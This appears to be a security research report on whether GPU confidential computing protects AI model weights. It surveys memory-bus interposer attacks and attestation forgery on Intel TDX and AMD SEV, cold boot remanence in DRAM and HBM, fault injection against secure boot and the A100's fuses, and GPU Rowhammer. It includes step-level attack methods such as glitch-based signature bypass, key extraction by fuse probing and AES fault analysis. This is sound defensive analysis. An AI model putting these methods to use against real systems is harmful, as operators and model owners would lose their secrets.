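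In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used an interposer to make memory modules discard selected writes without the CPU detecting it. When the CPU later reads the address, it gets the previous ciphertext, which decrypts correctly because neither the key nor the address has changed. The interposer's parts cost $159 per unit in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. It runs at the full speed of the memory, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus, which made them easier to detect.

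De Meulemeester and colleagues' main attack on TDX targets page tables, which record what physical memory a virtual machine may use. Trusted Intel firmware manages these tables and fills each new one with empty entries before use. If the interposer drops those writes, the new table keeps the memory's previous contents, which the attacker has set up to be useful entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server. The researchers report that this step works every time.

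The attacker's next step depends on how the operator has configured TDX. In the default mode, one virtual machine can now overwrite the memory of another. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine. Because they did not have the victim's key, the settings they overwrote decrypted to random bits, so each attempt had a 50 percent chance of turning the debug bit on. Once it was on, the hypervisor could copy the victim's memory in plaintext. They then restored the original ciphertext, and the victim continued to run with its attestation unchanged.

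TDX also has a stricter mode that adds a MAC to the data. This mode prevents the debug attack, because data written under one virtual machine's key fail the check under another's. But an attacker can still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they own. When a virtual machine starts, TDX records a measurement, which is a hash of the initial software, and signs it when a customer asks for proof. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor, then uses the altered page tables to replace its measurement with a trusted machine's. The MACs are valid because all of this happens under the attacker's own key. TDX then signs a report that describes the backdoored machine as the trusted one.

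Intel's older version of SGX, for desktop and laptop chips, resisted these attacks. It protected against replay, and its encryption gave a different ciphertext at every write. Chuang and colleagues attribute Intel's change of design to the growth in encrypted memory, from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel discontinued the old design partly because of its performance. An H100's 80 GB is about 160 times the old limit, and GPU memory is also much faster than server memory, so copying the old design would slow the GPU by an amount that simulation would have to estimate.

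### How a broken CPU exposes an untouched GPU

A customer who rents a confidential GPU has to verify both the virtual machine and the GPU. On a Blackwell server with an Intel CPU, the customer checks a TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing confidential workloads, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor" of this pair. NVIDIA's report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not that this GPU will receive the customer's data. The customer relies on the virtual machine to check that.

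Chuang and colleagues broke that connection with the Intel key they had stolen. An attacker with such a key can run unprotected software and sign a report that presents it as a genuine TDX virtual machine. They also found that they could pass off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Both reports carry valid signatures, so the customer's software accepts them and sends its secrets to the attacker.

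They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network. One hosts programming notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any protection. An attacker could also defeat a stricter check that the CPU and GPU belong to the same server, if the virtual machine supplies the evidence for that check. The attacker would program the virtual machine to supply false evidence and forge a TDX report to make the machine appear trustworthy.

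Encrypting HBM would not stop this theft, or one that used an identity key taken from a GPU's fuses. Extracting that key requires attacking the inside of a chip, whereas TEE.fail needed only cheap equipment connected to ordinary server memory.

DDRop offers another route, in which the CPU and GPU can both be genuine but the software in the virtual machine is not what the customer expects. Because the virtual machine handles the weights first, a backdoor could copy them on their way to the GPU. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but that would be of little use here because the attack does not involve stealing a key.

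The debug attack could expose a service that is already running. The memory of the victim's virtual machine would contain the driver's copies of the session keys for traffic to the GPU. An attacker who had also recorded traffic on the PCIe link while the model was loading could use those keys to decrypt the weights. This would not require a weakness in the GPU. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not demonstrate this attack, which is inferred from the design of the H100.

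An attacker also does not always need physical access to break the CPU. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that interferes with how AMD's security processor sets up memory protection at start-up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change confidential virtual machines or forge their attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software attack that extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A secure GPU therefore needs either a much stronger CPU beside it or a form of attestation that does not depend on the CPU.

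### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD do not dispute the 2025 findings but decline to treat them as flaws they must fix. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. It responded similarly in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to address Battering RAM. Intel could not easily fix existing CPUs in any case. According to Chuang and colleagues, the company has indicated that no update to the CPU's microcode (its built-in low-level software) can change how the memory encryption works.

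Chuang and colleagues accept that Intel and AMD designed the server technologies for data centres and left physical security to the operator, and the vendors' published threat models support this. Many customers, however, buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator. In some blockchain networks, anyone can add a server from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation.

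De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically get the single short visit that DDRop requires. Technicians, administrators and contractors have access to server racks. Someone could plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module while a server is in transit or being set up. The authorities could also compel an operator to grant access. Intelligence services ordinarily use all of these methods, so the argument is stronger for AI weights than the vendors acknowledge in their replies. DDRop also makes a technician with a few minutes at a rack more dangerous, at least when an accomplice controls the server's software.

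NVIDIA aims to stop interposers on DDR memory, but it relies on the CPU makers' encryption to do so, and Intel and AMD exclude that attack from their threat models. NVIDIA's goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the server's main memory is protected, regardless of how well the GPU itself is protected.

Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded by verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, or by starting work on lists of individual CPUs known to be in safe places. These checks should stop a hobbyist who runs a server at home, but they offer much less protection against an employee of an approved data centre or a government that can give orders to the data centre's operator.

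### What carries over to HBM

HBM has no socket for an interposer like these, so an attacker would have to reach its wires inside the package by the methods of chip analysis. De Meulemeester and Wilke list two principled defences against BadRAM. One is stronger cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is "highly integrated memory", which they note is inflexible and limits the size of the memory. HBM is memory of this kind, and the server experiments support NVIDIA's view that it removes the cheap attack. The experiments do not show how much an expensive attack on HBM would cost.

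The attackers' control over software would also be hard to reproduce. Chuang and colleagues could choose which channel held the data they wanted. The administrator of an H100 server in confidential mode should not be able to do this with HBM, because the firewall keeps the host out of the protected region. A laboratory that managed to tap a few HBM wires might have to take whatever data passed over them. But it could read those data without a dictionary or a replay, because today's HBM holds plaintext.

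The RTX PRO 6000 is closer to the servers in these experiments because its encrypted memory is outside the GPU package. Its memory chips are soldered on, so adding an interposer would take more work than it does with a removable memory module, but the attacker would not have to open the package. NVIDIA has not described the card's encryption in enough detail to tell whether it shares the weaknesses of server memory encryption.

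The server attacks suggest that the cheapest way to encrypt HBM in a future GPU, AES-XTS without a MAC or freshness protection, would leave gaps. It would keep most weights confidential even from someone who reached the wires, but would do less to protect the page tables, programs and settings that share the memory. An attacker might not have to open the package. Someone who tampered with an HBM stack during manufacture could build in a circuit that discards writes, as DDRop does from outside, and a MAC alone would not detect the missing writes.

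## Experiments on data left in memory after power-off

DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off. Since 2008 researchers have used this delay to copy encryption keys from laptops, and in 2021 a group used it to copy neural networks from a small computer. No one has published a similar attack on a GPU. HBM probably holds data long enough for such an attack if the attacker cools it first. Reading the data would be harder, because the GPU's firmware controls access and nobody can move an HBM stack to another machine as they can a memory module.

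### How charge leaks from DRAM

A DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so circuits must refresh the memory by reading each value and writing it back. Lindenlauf (2015), in *Cold Boot Attacken auf DDR2 und DDR3*, gives the standard refresh interval as 64 milliseconds up to 85 °C and 32 milliseconds from 85 to 95 °C. Manufacturers choose these intervals to suit the weakest of billions of cells, and most cells hold their charge much longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) describes the usual way to measure how long cells retain data, which is to write a known pattern, stop refreshing, wait, and count the bits that have changed.

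A memory cell that has lost its charge reads as 0 or 1 depending on the chip's wiring. If the stored data was random, about half of the empty cells still match their old value by chance, so an error rate of 50 percent means that none of the data remains. Cooling slows the loss of charge, which is why attacks that read data left in memory after power-off are called cold boot attacks.

### Cold boot attacks on computers

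Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, tested six computers built between 1999 and 2007. At ordinary temperatures, the memory that decayed fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took about 35 seconds. They then sprayed the chips with an upside-down can of air duster, which cooled them to about −50 °C, and fewer than 1 percent of bits typically decayed in ten minutes.

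The researchers copied the memory in three ways. The simplest was to restart the computer with a small program that saved the old contents. The second was to cut the power before restarting, which gave the operating system no chance to clear the memory. The third was to move the modules to another computer, which also prevented the first computer's firmware from clearing them. The researchers recovered the keys of several disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker.

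Cells in a given chip decayed in a nearly fixed order and towards predictable values. A thief who keeps the chip can therefore test it afterwards to learn which bits are likely to be wrong. AES software also tends to store a key alongside the round keys derived from it. This redundancy let Halderman and colleagues rebuild nearly any 128-bit key with 10 percent of its bits decayed.

Later processors made the attack harder by scrambling data, combining it with pseudo-random numbers on its way to memory. Intel introduced scrambling to reduce electrical noise. When Gruhn and Müller tried cold boot attacks on DDR3 memory in 2013, they could not repeat the earlier results, and the data they copied from memory looked random. In *Lest We Forget* (2016), Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling undid the scrambling with at most 128 bytes of known data.

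Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, defeated the stronger scrambler that Intel used with DDR4 memory in its sixth-generation Core processors. That scrambler used 4,096 keys per memory channel, up from 16. Scrambling a block of zeros leaves the key itself in memory, and computers store a lot of zeros, so less than 16 MB of copied memory was enough to find all the keys. A GPU vendor that only scrambled its HBM would add little protection.

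The newest measurements are from the firmware company 3mdeb. Its *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) measures how long twelve DDR4 and DDR5 modules kept data without power at about 18 to 19 °C. Three desktop DDR5 modules appeared to lose everything immediately, while laptop DDR5 modules kept some data for up to a few seconds. One 4 GB DDR4 module kept traces of its data for two minutes, but an 8 GB module from the same product family lost its data almost immediately.

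| Study | Memory | Temperature | Time without power | Data lost or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halderman and colleagues | DDR2 (2006) | 25 to 44 °C | 40 s | 50% (everything) |
| Halderman and colleagues | DDR2 (2006) | −50 °C | 40 s | 0.025% |
| Halderman and colleagues | SDRAM (1999) | −196 °C | 60 min | 0.17% |
| Yitbarek and colleagues | DDR3 and DDR4 | −25 °C | About 5 s | 1 to 10% |
| 3mdeb | DDR4, longest-lasting module | 19 °C | 20 s | 5.8% |
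| 3mdeb | DDR5, desktop | 18 °C | Restarted at once | 50% (everything) |

The DDR5 result does not show that DDR5 is safe. 3mdeb did not cool the modules and ran each test only once. An instant jump to 50 percent doesn't prove that the cells had lost their data, because a scrambler with new keys after the restart would make intact data look random. 3mdeb disabled Intel's memory encryption for the desktop DDR5 tests but does not mention the scrambler in its account of them.

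### On-chip SRAM

Caches and registers use SRAM, which stores each bit in a loop of transistors and needs no refresh. SRAM loses its contents almost immediately without power, and cooling barely slows the loss. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks (2022) cooled a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, to −40 °C and cut its power for a few milliseconds. About half of the cache bits were wrong afterward.

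Mahmod and Hicks's attack, Volt Boot, needs no cooling. It uses the fact that modern processors have separate power supplies for different parts of the chip. They connected a bench power supply to a test pad on the circuit board, set it to the voltage already there (0.8 volts on the Raspberry Pi 4), and disconnected the main power. The bench supply kept the part of the chip with the caches powered, at a current of 8 milliamps. They then restarted the computer from a USB drive and read the first-level caches and the vector registers without errors. They could not recover the second-level cache because the Pi's video processor overwrites it during start-up.

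A GPU's caches hold plaintext weights, but their tens of megabytes are less than 0.1 percent of the 80 GB in an H100's HBM. Volt Boot would also need a power supply that can deliver more current. Mahmod and Hicks used one that could deliver more than 3 amps, because the cores briefly draw on it when the main power is cut. A data-centre GPU's cores draw hundreds of amps. Volt Boot matters more as a way to preserve the encryption key if a future GPU encrypts its HBM.

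### Measured retention in HBM

The best data on HBM come from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure. Some FPGAs have HBM in the package and, unlike GPUs, let the user change the refresh interval. In *Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors* (2022), Kwon, Wen and colleagues slowed the refresh of an HBM2 stack whose base die was at 70 °C. They report results for one pseudo-channel, a sixteenth of the stack. They found four wrong bits with half a second between refreshes, and 37,837, under 0.003 percent of the bits, with 2.048 seconds. The longer interval is 64 times the minimum retention time in the HBM2 standard.

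*ColumnDisturb* (2025), a study of errors caused by memory accesses, includes a similar baseline test in which four HBM2 chips went without refresh for up to 4 seconds. The power stayed on in both experiments. A power cut also removes the voltages that keep each cell's transistor switched off, so the charge may leak faster than these tests suggest, and their results are an attacker's best case at that temperature.

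No published study appears to measure how long HBM holds data after a power cut, but the equipment to do so exists. *A Modern Large-Scale Memory Characterization Laboratory* (2026) describes public designs for testing HBM2 on FPGA boards, and *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) tested 36 HBM2 chips on 18 boards. Cutting the power to such a board and reading the memory after a restart would answer much of the question, at least for HBM2. Neither paper's tests cover HBM3 or its successors.

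Heat makes the attack harder because DRAM loses data faster when hot. HBM sits next to one of the hottest chips in a server, and its layers trap heat, so it can reach the 85 °C threshold for faster refresh in normal use. But the attacker may be able to leave the GPU idle with the model loaded until it cools, then chill it further before cutting the power.

### Restarting the GPU in place

The closest published work to an attack on a GPU is *DeepFreeze* (2021), in which Won, Chatterjee and colleagues attacked a Raspberry Pi that passed neural networks to an Intel accelerator. They call the Pi's main memory SRAM, but it is DRAM. They could not unplug the memory, so they cooled it to −30 °C with an air duster, swapped the Pi's memory card for their own, and restarted it with a program that copied the old contents. The materials cost less than $10. They recovered the structure of the networks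 every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04 percent. Intel's software encrypted the stored model file, but this did not stop the attack because the Pi had to decrypt the model before using it.

The attack worked because the Pi ran whatever was on the card. An H100 runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and confidential mode disables the JTAG debugging port. An attacker on an H100 would need a flaw in signed firmware or a way to make the chip skip a check, such as fault injection.

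The attacker would also have to act before the GPU cleared its memory. The H100 wipes memory that programs release, but a sudden power cut prevents a wipe at shutdown, so protection then depends on clearing the memory at the next start. For PCs, *Dataplant* (2019) describes a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, that clears memory at power-on if the last shutdown was not clean.

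Error correction is another reason to clear the H100's HBM. Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data, and reading it before anything has written to it would cause false errors. Halderman and colleagues found that computers with this kind of memory overwrote it at start-up, and 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports the same. At about 3 terabytes per second, a GPU could overwrite 80 GB in under 30 milliseconds. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether the H100 clears its HBM after every loss of power, and before any replaceable firmware can read it.

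HBM2 has a minimum operating temperature of 0 °C, and according to a support note from Altera, an FPGA maker, the memory controller on one of its chips stays in reset until the chip reaches that temperature. If a GPU behaves the same way, an attacker who freezes the memory has to warm it before reading it. On the Raspberry Pi, the share of data that Won and colleagues recovered fell from 99.96 percent at −30 °C to 99 percent at −20 °C and 62 percent at −10 °C. HBM may hold data better, but warming it to 0 °C would cancel much of the benefit of freezing it.

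### Cooling the package and reaching the stack

An attacker who can't get past the firmware could try to read the HBM with other equipment. Moving the whole package to a new circuit board doesn't help, because the same GPU die would still control the memory. The attacker has to disconnect the HBM stack from the GPU, or at least take over its wires, and then supply it with power, refresh and commands.

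Yitbarek and colleagues point out that a determined attacker can desolder memory chips from a circuit board. HBM is much harder to remove, because melting the solder on its thousands of tiny connections would heat the cells that the attacker needs to keep cold. Grinding or cutting at low temperature avoids the heat but risks breaking the stack. HBM has a test port that gives direct access to the memory, but Kwon and colleagues note that the port is inaccessible after assembly. An attacker who opened the package might be able to reach it.

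Halderman and colleagues kept a module in liquid nitrogen for an hour with almost no data loss, and they cite a 1978 experiment in which a DRAM chip retained data for a week. If HBM behaves similarly, a laboratory would have hours to work on a frozen package. The harder problem is connecting to the package's memory, and nobody has published an attempt to do this. A state could practise on purchased GPUs filled with test data, but the real attack would require a package that somebody had frozen before or immediately after the power went off.

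Clearing memory at start-up does not help, since the GPU never restarts. The defence would have to be inside the memory. *CODIC* (2021) proposes DRAM that erases its contents whenever it powers on, which would work even when the memory is connected to the attacker's controller. HBM makers could in principle add such a function.

### How many errors a stolen copy can hold

A key with even one wrong bit cannot decrypt the data, but an attacker can search for the correct key if only a few bits are wrong. A 256-bit key with three wrong bits has about 2.8 million possible corrections, which a laptop can test quickly. With 26 wrong bits, about 10 percent of the key, the number rises to roughly 2¹¹⁷, which is too many to test unless the copied memory also contains the round keys.

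A neural network can still work with some errors in its weights. Suppose an H100's 80 GB of memory holds 40 billion 16-bit weights and errors fall at random. The last column shows the effect if the data had been encrypted with AES-XTS and the thief had the key. In that case, a single wrong bit ruins a whole 16-byte block, or eight weights.

| Wrong bits | Number in 80 GB | Plaintext weights with an error | AES-XTS blocks ruined |
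|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 19 million | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 640 million | 1.6% | 12% |
| 1% | 6.4 billion | 15% | 72% |
| 10% | 64 billion | 81% | Nearly all |

The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Many models store weights in the bfloat16 format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If the weight is 0.25, an error in the last fraction bit changes it to 0.252, which hardly matters. An error in the top exponent bit changes it to about 8.5 × 10³⁷, which could make the model's output meaningless. Such large values are easy to spot, and Won and colleagues treated any weight outside the range −5 to 5 as damaged and scaled it back. This check would miss an error in the sign bit, which changes 0.25 to −0.25.

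The stolen networks lost at most 0.5 percent of the originals' accuracy at the low error rate of the researchers' own attack. The researchers also simulated the higher error rates of earlier cold boot attacks, in which 1 percent of ones turned into zeros and 0.1 percent of zeros turned into ones. At those rates, accuracy fell by up to 70 percent. To repair the networks, the researchers trained each damaged copy to match the original's outputs on a small set of images. This reduced the loss to less than 10 percent in most cases and about 14 percent at worst. Repeating the theft and taking a majority vote on each bit did not help, because the same bits failed each time.

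These were small image classifiers with 32-bit weights. In a 16-bit weight, the sign and exponent take up more than half the bits, so a random error is more likely to be serious. The repair also requires the original model's outputs. A thief could get some of them from a commercial service, although training a very large model on them would take substantial computing power.

Halderman and colleagues noted that error correction could help the thief. Server memory commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64-bit word, enough to repair one error per word. If a GPU did the same and the thief copied the check bits too, only about 23,000 words out of ten billion would remain damaged at an error rate of 0.003 percent. At 1 percent, about 16 percent of words would have more errors than the code could repair.

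A stolen copy of a model with 0.003 percent of its bits wrong would probably be usable, and one with 1 percent wrong might be worth repairing. Losing all the data from a GPU is a bigger problem for the thief, who loses about 8 percent of a one-terabyte model with each H100 that warms up too soon.

### Encryption with a key that disappears at power-off

If the GPU encrypted its HBM with a random key that existed only on the die, an attacker using either route would recover only ciphertext, even if the memory kept its charge for a week. The owner would also not have to rely on the GPU clearing its memory in time. Yitbarek and colleagues recommend this kind of encryption for ordinary computers, with a new key at each start.

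Encryption does little against an attacker who waits for the GPU to restart and reload the model, then takes control of the running GPU. Yitbarek and colleagues also acknowledge that their lowest-overhead design, which mixes the address into the encryption but uses no changing counter, does not stop someone from recording or replaying traffic on the memory bus.

The protection also depends on the key being erased. The key would sit in SRAM or registers on the GPU die, and Volt Boot shows that an attacker may be able to keep these powered while the rest of the chip restarts. Mahmod and Hicks suggest clearing SRAM in hardware at start-up and allowing only authenticated software to run. The GPU should erase the memory key on every reset, even if part of the chip never lost power, and no firmware should be able to read it. An attacker would then have to read the key from the die while the GPU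 was still running.

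## Fault-injection experiments on processors and GPU memory

Fault injection means forcing a chip into an error, for instance by briefly lowering its supply voltage. A well-timed error can make a security processor run an attacker's software or leak its keys. Researchers have used fault injection against AMD's server CPUs and an NVIDIA chip for embedded computers. In November 2026 an engineer also used it to break the fuse controls of the GA100, the die in NVIDIA's A100 data-centre GPU. No one appears to have published such an attack on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. A program can also cause faults by accessing DRAM in a pattern that flips bits it has no permission to change. This works on some NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, but published attempts on GPUs with HBM have failed.

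### How one error can defeat secure boot

A processor's circuits work in step with a clock, and each signal has to arrive before the next tick. Transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage drops, so if an attacker briefly shorts the supply to ground, some signals arrive late, and the chip may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. An electromagnetic attack has a similar effect without soldering. The attacker holds a small coil over the chip and sends a pulse through it, which induces currents in the wiring below. A laser is more precise. It releases charge in the silicon and can switch transistors in an area a few micrometres wide, but the beam has to reach bare silicon.

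Most such errors do nothing or crash the chip. The most useful ones tend to occur during secure boot, in which a chip checks its firmware before running it. A typical secure boot has five steps.

| Step | Normal operation | What a fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fuses | The chip learns that debugging is off and which public key to trust | The chip misreads a setting and opens its debug port |
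| Load the firmware | The chip copies firmware from flash into its own memory | The copy is damaged, so the next step rejects it |
| Check the signature | The chip calculates whether the signature is valid | The result is usually "invalid" |
| Act on the result | The chip runs valid firmware and otherwise stops | The chip fails to stop and runs the attacker's firmware |
| Lock the secrets | The firmware hides keys before later software starts | Keys stay readable |

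Forging a signature is infeasible, but an attacker can use a fault to bypass the signature check. After checking the signature, the chip acts on the result with an instruction such as "if the signature is invalid, stop". If the fault makes the chip skip this instruction, it runs the attacker's firmware even though it correctly calculated that the signature is invalid. Careful designers repeat the check and add fault detectors so that one error is not enough to bypass it.

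A low success rate does not protect a chip that an attacker can restart indefinitely. If an attempt takes one second and one in 10,000 succeeds, success takes about three hours on average. But restarts erase the session keys, so repeated attempts suit an attacker who owns the GPU and wants the identity key in its fuses. Someone trying to read weights left in a frozen HBM stack may get only one attempt before the GPU clears the memory or the charge drains.

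A fault in an encryption engine can also reveal the key. In the last round of AES, the chip replaces each byte x with S(x), where S is a fixed public table, and combines it with a byte k of the last round key:

c = S(x) ⊕ k

Suppose the attacker has the chip encrypt the same data again and flips one known bit of x, written as e. The faulty output is c′ = S(x ⊕ e) ⊕ k. Combining the two outputs cancels the key:

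c ⊕ c′ = S(x) ⊕ S(x ⊕ e)

Only two or four of the 256 possible values of x fit this equation, and each gives one candidate for k. A second fault, in a different bit, usually leaves a single candidate. Repeating this for all 16 bytes gives the round key, which is enough to calculate a 128-bit AES key.

The attacker needs to see a correct and a faulty encryption of the same input. The PCIe link should not provide such a pair, because the counter in AES-GCM gives AES a new input every time. With AES-XTS in HBM, inputs would repeat, but the attacker would have to read the ciphertext from wires inside the package as well as inject the faults, and would need extra faults to deal with the address mask.

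### Attacks on security processors

AMD's server CPUs contain a small security processor that manages the keys of encrypted virtual machines. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used voltage faults to run their own code on this processor in all three CPU generations that then supported such machines (Zen 1 to Zen 3). Their altered firmware could decrypt a virtual machine's memory without breaking the encryption itself. They also extracted the keys behind AMD's attestation, which let an attacker fake attestation reports or present a computer as a legitimate destination when a cloud provider moves a virtual machine to another server. An attacker can use keys extracted from a purchased CPU to attack servers elsewhere, without physical access to them.

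A GPU with encrypted HBM could have the same weakness even if no firmware could read the memory key, because the memory controller decrypts data for any component that has permission to read it. An attacker who ran altered firmware on a rented-out GPU and controlled its attestation could wait for a customer to load a model and then read the weights.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) reports an attack on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip for embedded computers. A voltage fault switched on a hidden bootloader, which let the researchers run code with the highest privileges. They extracted the bootloader's code and the keys that decrypt later boot stages. NVIDIA confirmed the flaw and told them that its future chips contain countermeasures.

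Countermeasures can push attackers towards better equipment without stopping them. For a public challenge to break the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller with glitch detectors, Kévin Courdesses built a laser system to avoid triggering the detectors. Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired short pulses at the back of the silicon, using a less capable laser than a state laboratory would have.

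### The fuse attack on the A100's die

NVIDIA used the GA100 die in almost 20 products and set the differences between them partly with fuses, tiny links on the chip that a current can permanently change. One of these products, the CMP 170HX, was a card for mining cryptocurrency. One version lets software use only 8 GB of the about 80 GB of HBM in the package.

*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes a voltage fault that lets an operator blow arbitrary fuses on the GA100. Kate used it to turn a mining card into what is effectively an 80 GB A100. The work builds on Jon Pry's research into defeating a protection in the GPU's secure coprocessor. Kate told NVIDIA about the flaw before publishing and writes that another researcher had found it independently.

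The custom circuit board costs about $8 to $10, according to Leong (2026) in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that the board uses a microcontroller to cause the voltage drops, and that the attack requires soldering and between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts. A mistake can destroy the card. All 80 GB worked on nine of the ten cards that Kate examined, but this figure reflects how many cards had sound memory and doesn't measure how often a glitch succeeds.

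Nobody can economically restore a blown fuse, so in a safe design every blown fuse adds a restriction. Kate points out that on the GA100, blowing some fuses removes restrictions. Leong writes that the glitch also bypasses secure boot, which goes further than Kate's summary, where Kate claims control over the fuses and doesn't mention stolen keys or data.

Control over the fuses might still be enough to extract a key. Suppose a GPU derives its public key from secret bits in its fuses, where a blown fuse means 1. The attacker blows the fuse for one bit and restarts the GPU. If the public key changes, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. After 256 tests, the attacker would know the original 256-bit secret but would have ruined the GPU. The method would fail if the chip blocked changes to the key fuses or refused to start with a damaged key. The risk is theoretical, but it is a reason for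 NVIDIA to say whether later GPUs have this flaw.

The attack on the A100 shows that an amateur with cheap parts can disturb a security function on a large GPU with HBM. It does not contradict NVIDIA's statement about countermeasures in later chips, because the A100 came out in 2020, before the Tegra X2 paper.

### Scaling up to a 1,000-watt GPU

The Tegra X2 and RP2350 use a few watts, while a B200 can draw about 1,000. The regulators and capacitors that steady the GPU's main supply at that power would also resist a brief drop in voltage, so it would be hard to disturb that supply with a small board.

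An attacker may not need to disturb the GPU's main power supply, because large chips usually have several supplies, and the one feeding the fuses or a security processor may be much smaller. Kate's attack worked on the fuse controller and did not have to disrupt the compute units. During secure boot, the GPU draws far less than its full power because its compute units are idle. The low power draw would help a laser attacker, who has to remove the cooler to reach the silicon. The back of the GPU die usually faces the cooler, so the attacker might not have to grind away much of the package.

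The published attacks don't show how Hopper and Blackwell supply power to their security processors, or whether these processors detect faults. A voltage regulator inside the package could smooth out disturbances from the circuit board, but it would not stop faults injected with a laser. The attacker would also have to find a small security circuit on a die of about 800 square millimetres, which a state could do in advance on GPUs it had bought.

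Boot-time attacks are weak evidence of how difficult it would be to inject a fault into a running GPU. An attacker who wants the weights already in the GPU's memory cannot restart it thousands of times, and has to inject the fault while the compute units are drawing hundreds of watts.

### Flipping bits by reading memory

DRAM stores bits in rows and has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates a row so often before the next refresh that it can flip bits in the rows next to it. The attacker only has to run a program on the GPU and doesn't need physical access.

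Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card by repeatedly activating nearby rows. They attacked the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, where a flip took at least 12,300 activations within one refresh period. The memory has a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), so the researchers overwhelmed it with decoy rows. They found eight flips in four banks. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight cut one image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to almost zero.

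Later attacks used Rowhammer to read memory rather than damage models. In 2026, three groups did this by changing entries in the GPU's page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes one of these attacks, GeForge, which gains access to the GPU's memory, then the host's memory, and finally full control of the host. A standard defence is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which host memory a device can reach. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the GPUBreach attack bypasses the IOMMU through a flaw in NVIDIA's drivers.

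NVIDIA recommended error correction (ECC) as the main defence, because the attacks produced few bit flips and ECC repairs single ones. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame this by producing far more flips. They found that the memory's own defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, each under two microseconds long. Their program activates the rows beside the target heavily for five intervals and uses only decoys in the sixth. The GPU merges repeated requests from one group of threads, so they spread the requests across groups. With ECC off, they measured 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer on the A6000. Gaining full control took about a minute.

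The ECC on these GPUs stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but three flipped bits can look like one, causing it to "repair" the wrong bit. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks and caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, plus one that it failed to recognise. That one error was enough to take over the host. Some of the detected errors also allowed a takeover if the IOMMU was off, because programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

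### GDDR results and HBM results

All the successful attacks on NVIDIA GPUs described here involve GDDR6. HBM cells are also vulnerable, but so far only experiments outside GPUs have shown it.

| Experiment | Hardware | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 8 flips in four banks |
| GPUHammer | A100 | HBM2e | No flips |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | GDDR6 | 72,000 to 377,000 flips per GB with ECC off |
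| GPUThor | RTX A6000 with ECC on | GDDR6 | 94 detected errors and one undetected |
| GPUThor | A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| Olgun and Osseiran | Six chips on FPGA boards | HBM2 | Flips, with large differences between chips |

In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun and Osseiran (2023) found that vulnerability to read disturbance varied between chips and between the stacked layers of the same chip. They also found an undocumented defence in one modern HBM2 chip, which counts activations to identify suspicious rows. The GPUHammer paper cites a threshold of around 20,000 activations for HBM2 from tests on FPGAs, which is not much higher than the A6000's 12,300.

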